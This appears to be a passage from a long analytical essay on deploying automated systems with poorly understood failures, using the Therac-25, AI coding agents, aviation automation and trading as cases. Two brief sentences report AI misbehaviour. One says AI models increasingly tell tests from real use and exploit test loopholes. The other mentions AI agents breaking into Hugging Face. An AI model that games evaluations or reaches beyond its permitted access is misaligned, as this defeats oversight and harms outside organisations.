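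What an outsider can learn from a deployment depends on how much of the cost of a failure the firm would pay. If the firm has weighed its gains and losses and would pay a fifth of the cost, deploying shows only that it believes the yearly chance of failure is below 13%, its break-even probability. If it were certain to pay the full cost, the same decision would show that it believed the chance was below 2.6%. Even then, its estimate could be wrong.

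## Why organisations deploy systems whose failures they cannot explain

Even a firm that would pay the full cost of a failure may deploy a system without knowing what could make it fail. This can be reasonable because the deployment test depends only on how likely a large failure is and how much it would cost, not on what would cause it.

A *poorly understood failure* is one whose cause, trigger or frequency the organisation cannot state in advance. Not knowing the cause creates quite different problems from not knowing the frequency.

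### Three states of knowledge

An organisation's knowledge of a failure can take three forms:

- It knows the cause and the rate. A crane's cable frays with use, and the maker knows roughly how many lifts it will last, so the firm replaces it early.
- It knows the rate but not the cause. One patient in 10,000 has a dangerous reaction to a medicine, and nobody knows why.
- It knows neither. The large failure in the running example has never happened, and the firm can only guess what would trigger it.

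A hospital can weigh a medicine's known rate of dangerous reactions against the lives the medicine saves, even if nobody knows what causes the reactions. But without knowing the cause, it cannot prevent them or predict when they will become more common. If researchers found that only people with a certain gene had the reaction, doctors could test for the gene and give patients who have it a different medicine. They would also know to expect more reactions where the gene was more common.

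Even though the firm does not know the rate *p*, knowing the cause would help, because the firm might be able to remove it.

### Relying on a long record

People took aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain. Psychiatrists have prescribed lithium to stabilise mood for more than half a century and still aren't sure why it helps. In both cases, doctors had good evidence that the drug worked.

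Convincing explanations can also be wrong. Surgeons once removed as much tissue as possible from women with breast cancer, believing this made the cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed that it did not. Researchers hoped that large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A would prevent lung cancer. In a trial among people at high risk, those who took the supplements had more cancer and more deaths than those who did not, and the trial ended early.

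Insisting on an explanation can therefore do harm. Suppose one program for reading scans misses 5 cancers in every 100 and gives no reasons, while a simpler program misses 10 but shows doctors which features it relied on. Choosing the simpler program means five more missed cancers in every 100, unless doctors can use its reasons to catch its mistakes. If they catch six of its ten misses and none of the other program's five, the simpler program leaves four cancers missed instead of five. A hospital can find out which program works better only by testing each with the doctors who will use it.

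The objection to relying on a record is that it covers only past conditions. Researchers once trained a model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, and it rated those with asthma as less likely to die than others. The rating was accurate because hospitals usually sent asthma patients straight to intensive care. But a hospital that used the ratings to decide who needed intensive care might have sent these patients to an ordinary ward, where more of them would have died. Only someone who knew why the asthma patients survived could have foreseen this danger.

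Software also changes more than medicines do. Aspirin is the same drug it was decades ago, whereas one software release in 2025 gave Waymo's whole fleet a new fault. A medicine's side effects also usually occur in each patient independently, so each patient is close to a separate test, whereas sites that share a fault are not.

Drug regulators can accept not knowing how a drug works partly because they are strict about trial results. About nine in ten drugs that enter clinical development never gain approval. An organisation that can't explain its system and hasn't put it through a comparable trial can't claim to be following medicine's example.

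### Finding rare failures through use

Some failures are so rare that a trial will probably miss them. If a fault occurs once in 100,000 operations, a trial of 10,000 operations has about a 10% chance of revealing it. A firm running a million operations a year would see it about ten times in the first year and could start looking for the cause.

Tests before release may also be getting less informative for AI. Bengio and colleagues report that AI models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. Dangerous capabilities could therefore go unnoticed until after deployment.

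But the firm may learn from failures that harm other people. If the fault injures someone each time it occurs, the firm learns about it from injuries to ten people. People who live near the firm's cranes have not agreed to this risk, unlike participants in a drug trial, who give their consent and have doctors watching for side effects.

An organisation also learns from using a system only if somebody connects the harm to the system and tells its other users. If ten hospitals each see one strange injury and don't share their reports, each may dismiss its case as a freak event.

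### Withdrawing the system

A firm might accept a poorly understood risk because it can stop using the system if something goes wrong. Suppose it plans to use the system for 20 years, with a 5% chance of a large failure each year. If it kept using the system even after a failure, it would suffer one large failure on average over the 20 years. If it went back to human operators after the first failure, the average would fall to 0.64, because the system could not fail again.

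That still leaves a 64% chance of losing $500 million. Withdrawing a system is much more useful when it gives small warnings before it does serious damage.

Withdrawing automation also becomes harder over time, as operators leave and the old equipment disappears. *Cognitive Debt* (Meng, 2026) presents a theoretical model, not yet tested against data, of how this could happen with AI. In the model, people lose a fixed share of their skill each year and regain some by working unaided or practising. If the loss is 10% a year, people who leave everything to AI and never practise keep 59% of their skill after five years.

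In the model, nobody notices the loss while the AI works, because output stays high. The loss becomes apparent only when the AI is unavailable, makes a serious mistake or is given an unfamiliar problem, which is when the firm most needs people who can take over. Staff who still have output targets to meet may then use more AI to fix its mistakes, and become even more dependent on it.

### When survival looks like safety

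The sociologist Diane Vaughan used the term *normalisation of deviance* for organisations coming to accept warning signs because no disaster has followed. She studied the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 after a seal in one of its booster rockets failed. Earlier shuttles had returned with damaged seals, and each safe return made the damage seem more acceptable.

An organisation makes a mistake when it counts every anomaly it survives as evidence of safety. If one anomaly in ten leads to disaster, it still has a 59% chance of surviving the first five. By then its managers may regard the anomaly as routine, although the sixth still has a one-in-ten chance of leading to disaster.

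People can draw too much comfort from uneventful years as well. In Meng's model, people revise their estimate of the yearly chance of a crisis by a simple rule:

new estimate = (1 – *λ*) × old estimate + *λ* × (1 if a crisis happened, 0 if not)

Here *λ* measures how strongly they react to the latest year. Suppose *λ* is 0.2 and the firm in the running example starts with an estimate of 3%, above its break-even probability of 2.6%. After one quiet year its estimate falls to 2.4%, so the system seems worth having.

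A more careful firm would barely change its estimate after a quiet year. Suppose it starts at 3% because it thinks the true chance is equally likely to be 1% or 5%. A quiet year has a 99% chance of happening if the true figure is 1% and a 95% chance if it is 5%, so it is only weak evidence for the lower figure. The firm's estimate should fall only to 2.96%, and would take ten quiet years to fall below 2.6%.

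Meng adds that the true risk may rise during the quiet years, because people rely on AI more and become worse at catching its errors. They would then feel safest shortly before a crisis. Whether this happens depends on how quickly people lose skill and how many of them use the same AI system.

### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a radiation machine for treating cancer, built by the state-owned Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machines gave six patients massive overdoses. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs what happened from lawsuits and regulators' documents. According to Leveson's *Medical Devices*, there was never an official investigation, so little is known about how AECL developed and checked the software. The case can show how organisations reason about unexplained failures, but it can't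 test whether automation is safer than people because the software mostly replaced hardware.

The machine had two modes. One treated patients with a beam of electrons, which magnets spread over a safe area. The other used a beam about 100 times as strong to make X-rays, and a metal filter absorbed much of the output. A turntable moved the right equipment into place for each mode. If the strong beam came on with the turntable in the wrong position, the patient could receive a huge dose.

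An earlier model, the Therac-20, had independent circuits and mechanical locks to prevent this. AECL left many of them out of the Therac-25 and relied on software checks instead. One programmer wrote the software over several years, starting from the code for an older machine.

In 1983 AECL analysed the safety of its Therac-25 radiation therapy machine but left out programming errors, on the grounds that extensive testing had reduced them. It put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at one in 100 billion, but did not justify the figure.

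The first known overdose happened in Marietta, Georgia, in June 1985. The patient told the technician that the machine had burned her, and the technician replied that this was impossible. The hospital's physicist later estimated that she had received one or two radiation doses of 15,000 to 20,000 rads, compared with about 200 in a normal treatment. He asked AECL whether the machine could deliver an electron beam without spreading it, and the company's engineers said no.

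In July a machine in Hamilton, Ontario, shut down five times during one treatment, each time showing that it had delivered no dose. The operator kept pressing the key to proceed, which was standard procedure. An AECL technician later estimated that the patient had received 13,000 to 17,000 rads.

AECL could not reproduce the malfunction. It suspected a faulty switch that signalled the turntable's position to the computer, so it redesigned that part of the system. It then told hospitals that its analysis showed an improvement of "at least five orders of magnitude", or 100,000-fold. But in its final report to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), it acknowledged that it could only suspect the cause.

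Such a figure can be accurate for one part but badly wrong for the whole machine. Suppose the switch caused one overdose in ten and software caused the rest. Making the switch 100,000 times more reliable would then prevent only about a tenth of the overdoses. Leveson and Turner think software probably caused the Hamilton accident too.

In December 1985 a patient in Yakima, Washington, developed striped burns after treatment with the Therac-25. The hospital staff considered several causes, and X-rayed her heating pad to see whether its wires matched the stripes. AECL, the machine's manufacturer, told them that the Therac-25 could not have caused the burns and that there had apparently been no similar injuries. The hospital recorded the cause as unknown. Its physicist later wrote that the staff had not suspected the machine because AECL had reported a large improvement to it.

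By March 1986, a hospital in Tyler, Texas, had used its radiation therapy machine for two years and treated more than 500 patients without a serious accident. By the rule of three, that record ruled out only accident rates above about 0.6% per patient. On 21 March, an operator typed "x" for X-ray instead of "e" for electron and quickly corrected it. The machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54" and a delivered dose far below the prescribed one. She pressed the key to proceed, as usual, and the beam hit the patient again as he was getting up to find help. He died five months later from complications of the overdose.

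AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day, could not reproduce the malfunction and suggested that the patient might have had an electric shock. An independent engineering firm found no electrical fault, and the hospital started using the machine again on 7 April. Four days later it overdosed another patient, who died within three weeks.

The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, then worked with the operator until they could reproduce the fault. The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets. If the operator changed the mode and finished editing within that time, one part of the software used the new setting while another kept the old one. AECL's engineer could not reproduce the fault until Hager told him he had to type quickly. A slow, careful tester would therefore never have found the fault, but an experienced operator could trigger it during routine work.

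The Therac-20 had the same fault. A physicist at the University of Chicago noticed that its fuses often blew when new students were learning to use it, and traced this to unusual ways of editing the settings. Nobody had been hurt, because hardware locks kept the beam off. The Therac-20's safety record depended partly on those locks, so it did not show that the same code would be safe without them.

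The FDA declared the Therac-25 defective in May 1986, but hospitals kept using it while AECL prepared a full set of fixes. As a temporary measure, they disabled the key operators used to go back and edit. In January 1987 a different fault may have given a second patient in Yakima 8,000 to 10,000 rads instead of the intended 86. A counter in the software returned to zero on every 256th pass through a routine, and on that pass the software skipped its check of the turntable. If an operator pressed the "set" button at that moment, the beam could come on with the turntable in the wrong place. Even if every press had a 1-in-256 chance of triggering the fault, a tester who pressed the button 50 times would have had an 82% chance of missing it.

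The following month, American and Canadian regulators told AECL to recommend that hospitals stop using the machine for routine treatment. The recommendation lasted until August.

Clinics kept using the Therac-25 for so long partly because operators had stopped treating malfunctions as warnings. One clinic reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. The Tyler operator testified that most malfunctions didn't affect patients' safety, and that her training had led her to think an overdose was virtually impossible. This closely fits Vaughan's idea of the normalisation of deviance.

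Hospitals also lacked the information to learn from one another. American rules required manufacturers, but not hospitals, to report serious injuries. According to Hager, AECL told him after the first Tyler accident that it knew of no overdoses, although it had investigated the one in Hamilton. Canada's regulator had asked AECL to make the machine shut down fully after a dose-rate malfunction, but the company only cut the number of times an operator could restart it, from five to three.

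Stopping use of the machines could also harm patients who needed them for cancer treatment. Even in February 1987, the FDA allowed treatment, with extreme caution, where a patient's need outweighed the risk.

AECL eventually corrected the software and added locks that worked independently of it, so the remedy did not depend on finding every fault. One of these was a circuit that shut off the beam after a single pulse that was too strong. An FDA official wrote that the agency could not be certain it had found every software problem, but was confident that the new safety features would prevent catastrophic results. In the deployment test, the locks greatly reduced *C*, the harm from a large failure, so the uncertainty about *p* mattered less.

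### AI agents in software development

An *AI agent* is a program that carries out a task with many steps, such as writing and testing a software change, with little supervision. Some companies now press their staff to use AI for such work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) notes that Shopify, an online-shopping company, made effective use of AI "a fundamental expectation" of every employee, and that Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, dismissed engineers who did not adopt it.

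A study by He and colleagues examined 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief announced in June 2025 that AI should double productivity within a year. The target was measured in *pull requests*, proposed code changes that colleagues normally review. The average active developer submitted 21.2 a month in early 2025 and 44.3 by April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

AI probably did not cause the whole increase. When the researchers compared developers with colleagues in the same months, they estimated that AI had raised output by a factor of 1.46. That figure is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it. The company also did not limit spending on AI tools, so the researchers regard their estimates as closer to an upper bound than an industry average. In some earlier experiments they cite, developers using AI finished tasks 21–56% faster,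 but in another, experienced developers took 19% longer.

The added changes did not lead to a sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes stayed roughly flat. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature.

The revert rate is weaker evidence about harm than it may seem. It counts changes that undo earlier work, but doesn't show whether AI or a person wrote that work. He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures miss defects, incidents and code that will be hard to maintain. Total harm can also rise while the rate stays flat, because there are more changes. They estimate that at April 2026 levels of AI use, each developer submitted 1.8 times as many pull requests as before and 1.4 times as many reversals.

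Meanwhile, people checked less of the code. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a reviewer's written comment fell from 39% to 21%. The company's total number of pull requests also roughly tripled, so about nine times as many went without human review. The share with automated reviews rose from about 19% to 84%. These reviews may catch many of the errors that people would have caught, but the study did not measure this.

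Managers might treat the flat revert rate as proof that the missing reviews were unnecessary, and then cut review further. That would be sensible if automated review worked as well as human review, but it would be normalisation of deviance if the unreviewed code contained faults that had not yet caused trouble. The company could find out which is true by having people carefully review a random sample of the changes that no person had checked.

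The study therefore leaves the main premise unproven in this case. To show that AI agents are safer than people, a company would have to count harms such as outages or leaks of customers' data separately for AI-written and human-written changes. For common kinds of harm, this would not take long. Suppose one in 10,000 human-written changes causes a serious outage. By the rule of three, 30,000 AI-written changes without an outage would show that AI was no worse. The company averaged about 7,000 pull requests a month over the study, so it could submit 30,000 in less than five months.

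But the AI could change before the count was finished, as Waymo's software does. Three new AI models came out between September 2025 and February 2026, and the company's logs did not record which model each developer used.

Withdrawing the AI would also be expensive. By April 2026 the company attributed about 90% of its pull requests to AI. If AI multiplied each developer's output by 1.46, the company would need about 46% more developers to produce as much without it. They would also have to maintain a lot of code that no person had reviewed.

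A count of outages would still miss some of the worst harm, because agents can damage organisations that never chose to use them. No measure of code quality at OpenAI would have included its agents' break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. An organisation can limit what a failing system can reach, which reduces such harm even if nobody can explain it in advance, as with the Therac-25. But unlike the locks on a radiation machine, limits on an agent's access may make it less useful, so a firm has a reason to loosen them after each year without an incident.

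## Automated flight control in aviation

Airlines have used automation for far longer than taxi companies have, so there is a much longer accident record to judge it by. Over that period fatal accidents became much rarer, but automation also contributed to some of the worst crashes.

### Which accidents each system prevents

An *autopilot* holds the height, heading and speed that the pilots select. It spares the crew hours of steering, during which a tired pilot might drift off course.

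A *flight management system* stores the route and guides the autopilot along it, while a map display shows the crew where they are. Both help prevent *controlled flight into terrain*, in which a crew flies a working aircraft into the ground, often because they are mistaken about their position. A *terrain awareness and warning system* also guards against this by comparing the aircraft's path with a database of the ground ahead. It sounds an alarm if the aircraft is on course to hit it, but the pilots normally have to pull up themselves.

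In a *fly-by-wire* aircraft, the pilot's controls send electrical signals to computers, which move the control surfaces. This lets the computers provide *envelope protection* by limiting any command that would overstress the aircraft or make it stall. A wing stalls, losing much of its lift, when its angle to the oncoming air (the *angle of attack*) is too steep. A pilot who pulls an A320's stick all the way back normally gets the steepest safe climb rather than a stall. Envelope protection is meant to prevent *loss of control in flight*, the biggest cause of fatal accidents over the last 20 years.

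### Airbus's accident rates

Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents 1958*, published in February 2026, divides passenger and cargo jets into four generations. The third, from 1980, introduced electronic displays and flight management. The fourth, from 1988, introduced fly-by-wire with envelope protection. Over the ten years to 2025, third-generation jets averaged 0.14 fatal accidents per million flights and fourth-generation jets averaged 0.04. Airbus counts an accident as fatal if anyone dies or is seriously injured.

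Fourth-generation jets made about 21 million flights in 2025. At the third generation's accident rate, they would have had about two more fatal accidents a year:

(0.14 – 0.04) × 21 = 2.1

This gives automation all the credit for the difference. Airbus also gives figures for the accidents that particular systems should prevent:

| Accident | Systems meant to prevent it | Change in fatal accident rate |
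|---|---|---|
| Flight into terrain | Flight management, map displays, terrain warning | 87% lower in generation 3 than in generation 2 |
| Loss of control | Fly-by-wire with envelope protection | 91% lower in generation 4 than in generation 3 |
| Running off the runway | Energy management and overrun warnings | 60% lower in generation 4 than in generation 3 |

These percentages are averages over the whole period from 1958 to 2025, so the differences between them partly reflect differences between decades. The third generation's record includes most of the 1980s, when very few fourth-generation aircraft were flying and pilots' training was less developed.

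More recent figures still support envelope protection. In the last ten years, third-generation jets had 0.06 fatal loss-of-control accidents per million flights and fourth-generation jets had none. If about half of the fourth generation's 293 million flights were in that decade, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 0.02 per million for its rate. Loss of control therefore accounts for more than half of the gap between the generations, or about 1.3 accidents a year at 2025 traffic levels. This is the part of the saving most likely to be due to envelope protection.

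Some of the remaining safety difference between jet generations probably has little to do with automation. All three fatal accidents that Airbus counted in 2025 involved third-generation jets. A regional jet collided with a military helicopter, a 747 freighter veered off a runway, and an MD-11 freighter crashed during take-off. Envelope protection would probably not have prevented any of them. Older jets often end up as freighters or with poorer airlines, while airlines that can afford new jets can usually afford better training and maintenance. A fairer comparison would follow airlines that fly both generations on similar routes.

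Airbus also has a commercial interest in the result, because its aircraft made 79% of fourth-generation flights in 2025. Two of its choices favour that generation. It leaves out the June 2025 crash of a Boeing 787, which killed 260 people, because investigators have not yet established the cause. It also puts the Boeing 737 MAX in the third generation. This is reasonable as engineering, since the MAX has mostly conventional controls and lacks full envelope protection. But an automated system helped cause both of its fatal crashes, so they should count against automation when its safety is assessed.

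These choices change the result only moderately. If each generation had made as many flights in every year of the decade as it did in 2025, the published rates would mean about 20 fatal accidents for the third generation and eight for the fourth. Moving the two MAX crashes to the fourth generation would reduce the saving from 2.1 accidents a year to about 1.6, and adding the 787 would reduce it to about 1.5. The saving would probably fall slightly further than this, because the fourth generation made fewer flights in earlier years.

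Airbus's figures are also limited to comparing older automation with newer, because jets of every generation have both pilots and autopilots. They don't measure how safe flying would be without automation.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. At 35,000 feet over the Atlantic, ice crystals blocked its pitot probes, the tubes that provide the pressure readings its computers use to calculate airspeed. The aircraft had three probes, but they were of the same design and in the same cloud, so the ice blocked all of them in a common-cause failure.

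Without reliable airspeed readings, the autopilot disconnected and the flight controls switched to a mode without stall protection. The aircraft was still flying normally, and the crew needed only to hold its pitch and engine power roughly steady. But the pilot at the controls pulled back on the stick. The aircraft climbed almost 3,000 feet, lost speed and stalled, while a stall warning sounded for 54 seconds.

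The speed readings returned within about a minute, but the crew never regained control. A pilot has to lower the nose to end a stall, but this pilot mostly kept raising it. The stall warning may have added to the confusion. When the measured speed fell very low, the computers treated the angle-of-attack readings as invalid and stopped the warning. If the pilot then lowered the nose, the speed rose and the warning started again, as though he had done the wrong thing. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing everyone on board.

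The BEA, France's air accident investigator, concluded in its 2012 report that the two co-pilots had received no training in flying by hand at high altitude with unreliable airspeed. Other crews had lost their speed readings in the same way and flown on safely, but this depended on skills that pilots had few chances to practise because of the automation.

The crash is too old to affect Airbus's latest ten-year averages, as is the December 2014 crash of an AirAsia A320, which killed 162 people after the autopilot and stall protection disconnected and the crew stalled the aircraft. The fourth generation's recent record of no fatal loss-of-control accidents therefore does not mean that such accidents cannot happen.

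### The ironies of automation

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), before either crash. She argued that designers automate tasks because they consider people unreliable, but leave people to do whatever the designers cannot automate. That usually includes taking over when the automation fails. The operator has less practice than before the task was automated, and faces a harder task because something has already gone wrong.

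Designers also ask the operator to watch for failures. Bainbridge pointed out that people cannot pay close attention for long to something that rarely changes, which is one source of automation complacency. She concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on operator training. A firm that cuts training spending when it automates could therefore make a large failure more damaging.

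Most pilots can't learn to handle very rare failures through experience on the job. A pilot who makes 300 flights a year for 30 years makes 9,000 flights. If the autopilot hands over a serious problem once in 100,000 flights, fewer than one in ten such pilots will ever face one.

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner and colleagues tested how well 16 airline pilots had kept their skills by having them fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand fairly well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising failed instruments. Pilots who reported thinking about the flight while the automation was on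 tended to keep these skills better.

*Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016), a larger study, found that hand skills fade too. In it, 126 airline pilots flew a precision approach by hand in a simulator. Long-haul pilots, who make far fewer landings than short-haul pilots, were less accurate, though the two groups may have differed in other ways. The two studies can both be right, because a pilot can control an aircraft adequately and still be less precise than a colleague with more practice. Air France 447 fits the earlier study's finding about thinking, because the co-pilot could move the stick but the crew did not recognise that the aircraft had stalled.

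Airlines can restore some of this practice in simulators. Since 2019 American airlines have had to train pilots to recover from full stalls. But a pilot in a simulator often knows that an emergency is coming, which makes it easier to recognise.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted higher and further forward. At a high angle of attack, they made the nose rise more easily than certification rules allowed. Boeing corrected this with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS).

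MCAS worked only when the autopilot was off and the wing flaps were up. If a sensor showed a high angle of attack, the software tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. The pilot could reverse the movement with switches on the control column, but MCAS acted again five seconds after the pilot released them if the sensor reading was still high.

Boeing first designed MCAS to move the stabiliser by up to 0.6 degrees, and only if a second measurement also showed an extreme manoeuvre. It later extended the software to lower speeds, raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and dropped the second condition. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight, so a single faulty sensor could make it push the nose down repeatedly.

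Suppose a sensor gives a badly wrong reading once in 100,000 flights. A system that relies on one sensor will receive bad data that often. A system that compares two sensors, and switches itself off if they disagree, will act on bad data only if both are wrong in the same way. If their failures were independent, both would fail together only once in 10 billion flights. Engineers can't assume independence, as the ice on Air France 447 shows, but even imperfect redundancy would have helped in the MAX crashes, because only one sensor was wrong in each.

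In October 2018 a wrongly calibrated sensor triggered MCAS more than 20 times on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta. The aircraft crashed into the sea, killing 189 people. The evening before, a different crew had encountered the same fault in the same aircraft, cut the power to the stabiliser's motor and landed safely. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines crew also cut the power, but at high speed they could not move the stabiliser enough by hand. They restored the power, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and the aircraft crashed, killing all 157 people on board.

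Pilots had not known about MCAS before the first crash. Boeing had asked the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to leave it out of the pilots' manual. The FAA officials responsible for pilot training requirements agreed, believing that the software still activated only in rare, high-speed conditions. In a 2021 agreement with American prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived those officials. Prosecutors charged only one person, one of those two pilots, and a jury acquitted him in 2022.

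Boeing had a commercial reason to keep training short. Airlines wanted to move pilots from older 737s to the MAX with a brief computer course, because simulator sessions are expensive and take pilots away from work. According to a 2020 report by the transport committee of the US House of Representatives, Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if the FAA required simulator training.

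After the Lion Air crash, the FAA estimated that without a fix the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime of several decades. Over 45 years, that would average one crash every three years, with fewer in the early years, when the fleet was small. The FAA told pilots how to respond to the fault but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, and the second crash came less than five months after the first.

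The MAX had made fewer than a million flights by then, so its fatal accident rate was more than two per million flights, at least 14 times Airbus's ten-year average for third-generation jets. Regulators around the world grounded it, and the FAA did not let it return until November 2020. The revised MCAS compares readings from both sensors and acts only once for each high reading. Pilots must also train for it in a simulator.

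In January 2020 Boeing put the cost of the grounding at more than $18 billion. A $1 million discount on each of the roughly 5,000 MAX aircraft that airlines had ordered would have cost it only about $5 billion. Boeing's loss was also far greater than the value a regulator would place on the 346 lives, which is about $3.5 billion at $10 million each. Boeing therefore did not gain by leaving other people to bear the loss. It seems to have badly underestimated the chance of a crash, though individual managers may have had more to gain from meeting a deadline than from questioning the design.

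The 2021 agreement required Boeing to pay $2.5 billion, most of it in compensation to airlines, and in return prosecutors suspended a fraud charge. In 2024 prosecutors decided that Boeing had broken the agreement. The company agreed to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the deal. In 2025 prosecutors agreed to drop the charge if Boeing paid or invested $1.1 billion, including $445 million more for the victims' families. The judge criticised the new agreement but dismissed the case that November, and some of the families challenged his decision. Boeing has settled most of the families' civil claims separately.

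Passengers said they would avoid the MAX, but there is less evidence that they did. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll in December 2020, more than half of American adults said they would be unlikely to fly on one after hearing about its safety record. The travel site Kayak reported that use of its filter for excluding the MAX rose about fifteenfold in January 2024, after a panel blew out of one in flight. If few travellers used the filter before, a fifteenfold rise may involve few people, and those who used it did not necessarily pay more for another flight. Airlines can also change the aircraft after passengers have booked, so full flights do not show that passengers accepted the risk.

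Airlines have expert knowledge of aircraft, and they kept buying the 737 MAX. Ryanair ordered 75 more in December 2020, within weeks of the FAA approving the aircraft's return to service. But airlines that already fly 737s would have to spend heavily on training and spare parts to switch to Airbus, and Boeing was reportedly offering discounts, so these orders are not clear evidence that airlines were confident the aircraft was safe.

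### The A320 recall

On 30 October 2025 a JetBlue A320 was cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth air when its nose dropped without any command from the pilots. The autopilot corrected the drop after four or five seconds, according to BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*. The aircraft lost only about 100 feet, but 22 people had minor injuries, according to an official record reproduced by NTSB Reports (2025), an independent website.

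JetBlue traced the fault to one of the two computers that control the elevators and ailerons, the surfaces that tilt and roll the aircraft. It replaced the computer and reported the fault to the FAA, according to AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025* (2026). AirlineGeeks' *A320’s Sudden Descent Linked to Faulty Computer* (2025) reports that the new computer passed its tests and the aircraft returned to service.

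Airbus tested possible causes of the JetBlue incident in a simulator connected to real aircraft components. According to *Single Event Upset*, an account by the Belgian space-weather centre SIDC, Airbus ruled out everything except a single event upset, in which a high-energy particle hits a chip and changes a 0 to a 1 or the reverse. The problem may not be limited to one broken part, because every aircraft with the same software could have the same weakness.

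On 28 November Airbus told airlines to make repairs, and European and American regulators made its instructions compulsory the same day. Hepher (2025) reported in *Airbus A320 repairs must be before next flight, bulletin shows* that airlines had to make the repairs before the next flight, except for flights without passengers to a repair base. About 6,000 aircraft were potentially affected. By 1 December, fewer than 100 still needed the work (Airbus, 2025).

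Airlines made most of the repairs by going back to the previous version of the software, which took a few hours at most, according to ch-aviation (2025). About 1,000 older jets needed new hardware, according to people quoted in *Airbus warns A320 fleet needs software fix after incident* (Kammel and Philip, 2025).

JetBlue's report of an event on one aircraft let Airbus find a possible fault in thousands. Grounding the unrepaired aircraft immediately stopped them from flying with the suspected fault, and returning to older software removed it before anyone fully understood it. After the Lion Air crash, Boeing could not return the MAX to a version without MCAS because none had ever been approved, so regulators could only ground the aircraft or let it fly with a known fault.

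The recall was probably worth its cost even if another serious failure was unlikely. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) estimates that about 550 American aircraft needed the work, at $255 each for labour, or $140,250 excluding parts and cancelled flights. Suppose the whole recall cost $100 million worldwide. At $10 million per life, a regulator would value the lives of the 124 people on the JetBlue flight at $1.24 billion. The recall would then be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of a crash that killed as many people by at least 8 percentage points. A smaller reduction would be enough if we also counted the loss of the aircraft and a long grounding.

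The delay before the recall still carried some risk. On 11 and 12 November, while the aircraft were flying with the suspect software, a solar storm raised radiation at cruising height to nearly ten times its normal level, the highest in almost 20 years. Cosmic rays normally affect one aircraft at a time, but a storm like this could disrupt computers on many aircraft within a few hours.

The cause is still uncertain. Airbus (2025) blamed "intense solar radiation", but SIDC points out that there was no solar particle storm on the day of the incident and considers a cosmic ray more likely. Aircraft designers have known about such particles for decades. Daniels (2026), in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, explains that several computers usually make the same calculation, so correct results can outvote a corrupted one. Software can also keep three copies of important data. He suspects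 the update added a function that the other computers did not check, but says this is a guess.

In *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?*, the safety engineer Ladkin (2025) was surprised that the update had made a previously sound system worse. As with Waymo's school-bus fault, years of safe operation with earlier versions were weak evidence that the new one was safe.

An earlier accident is a reason not to accept the particle explanation too soon. In 2008 a Qantas A330 pitched down violently, injuring more than 100 people. Australian investigators, who took three years to complete their report, found that a faulty sensor unit had sent false spikes in its angle-of-attack readings, and that a limitation in the flight-control software let those spikes push the nose down. They concluded that a particle strike was extremely unlikely.

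The American investigation of the JetBlue incident had not reached a final conclusion in the latest official record. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (July 2026) still calls the computer's malfunction only a "possible contributing factor". It keeps the ban on the suspect version and warns that, in the worst case, uncommanded elevator movement could exceed the aircraft's structural limits.

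## Automated trading in finance

Trading firms adopted automation mainly to trade faster, more cheaply and with fewer mistakes, whereas airlines adopted it partly to prevent crashes. A trading program can respond to a price in millionths of a second and follow thousands of shares at once, and it doesn't make typing errors.

It is hard to tell from the number of past collapses whether automation makes a market less likely to collapse, because collapses are rare and also happened when people did all the trading. In October 1929, for instance, American share prices fell by more than 10% on each of two consecutive trading days.

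### What investors gained

In *algorithmic trading*, a program decides when, how much or at what price to buy or sell. Some programs split an investor's large order into many small ones. Others act as market makers, offering to buy a share at one price and sell it at a slightly higher one. Investors pay the gap between the two prices, called the *spread*. Someone who buys 1,000 shares at $20.02 and immediately sells them at $20.00 loses $20. A narrow spread is one sign of *liquidity*, which means people can trade quickly without moving the price much.

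Spreads on American shares narrowed as algorithms took over, but other changes may also have contributed, such as the exchanges' move in 2001 from quoting prices in sixteenths of a dollar to quoting them in cents. *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?* (Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld, 2011) isolated the effect of algorithms using a change at the New York Stock Exchange. Until 2003, the dealers who managed trading in each share posted its best prices by hand. The exchange then began posting them automatically, which gave algorithms faster feedback. It started with six heavily traded shares in January and reached the last ones in May, so the researchers could compare shares that had automatic quotes with shares that did not yet have them.

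Spreads narrowed for the shares of large companies, and market makers lost less to better-informed traders. The evidence for smaller companies was weaker. The method assumes that automatic quotes affected spreads only by helping algorithms. Fresher prices may have helped human traders too, though someone placing an order by phone gains little from a price a few seconds newer.

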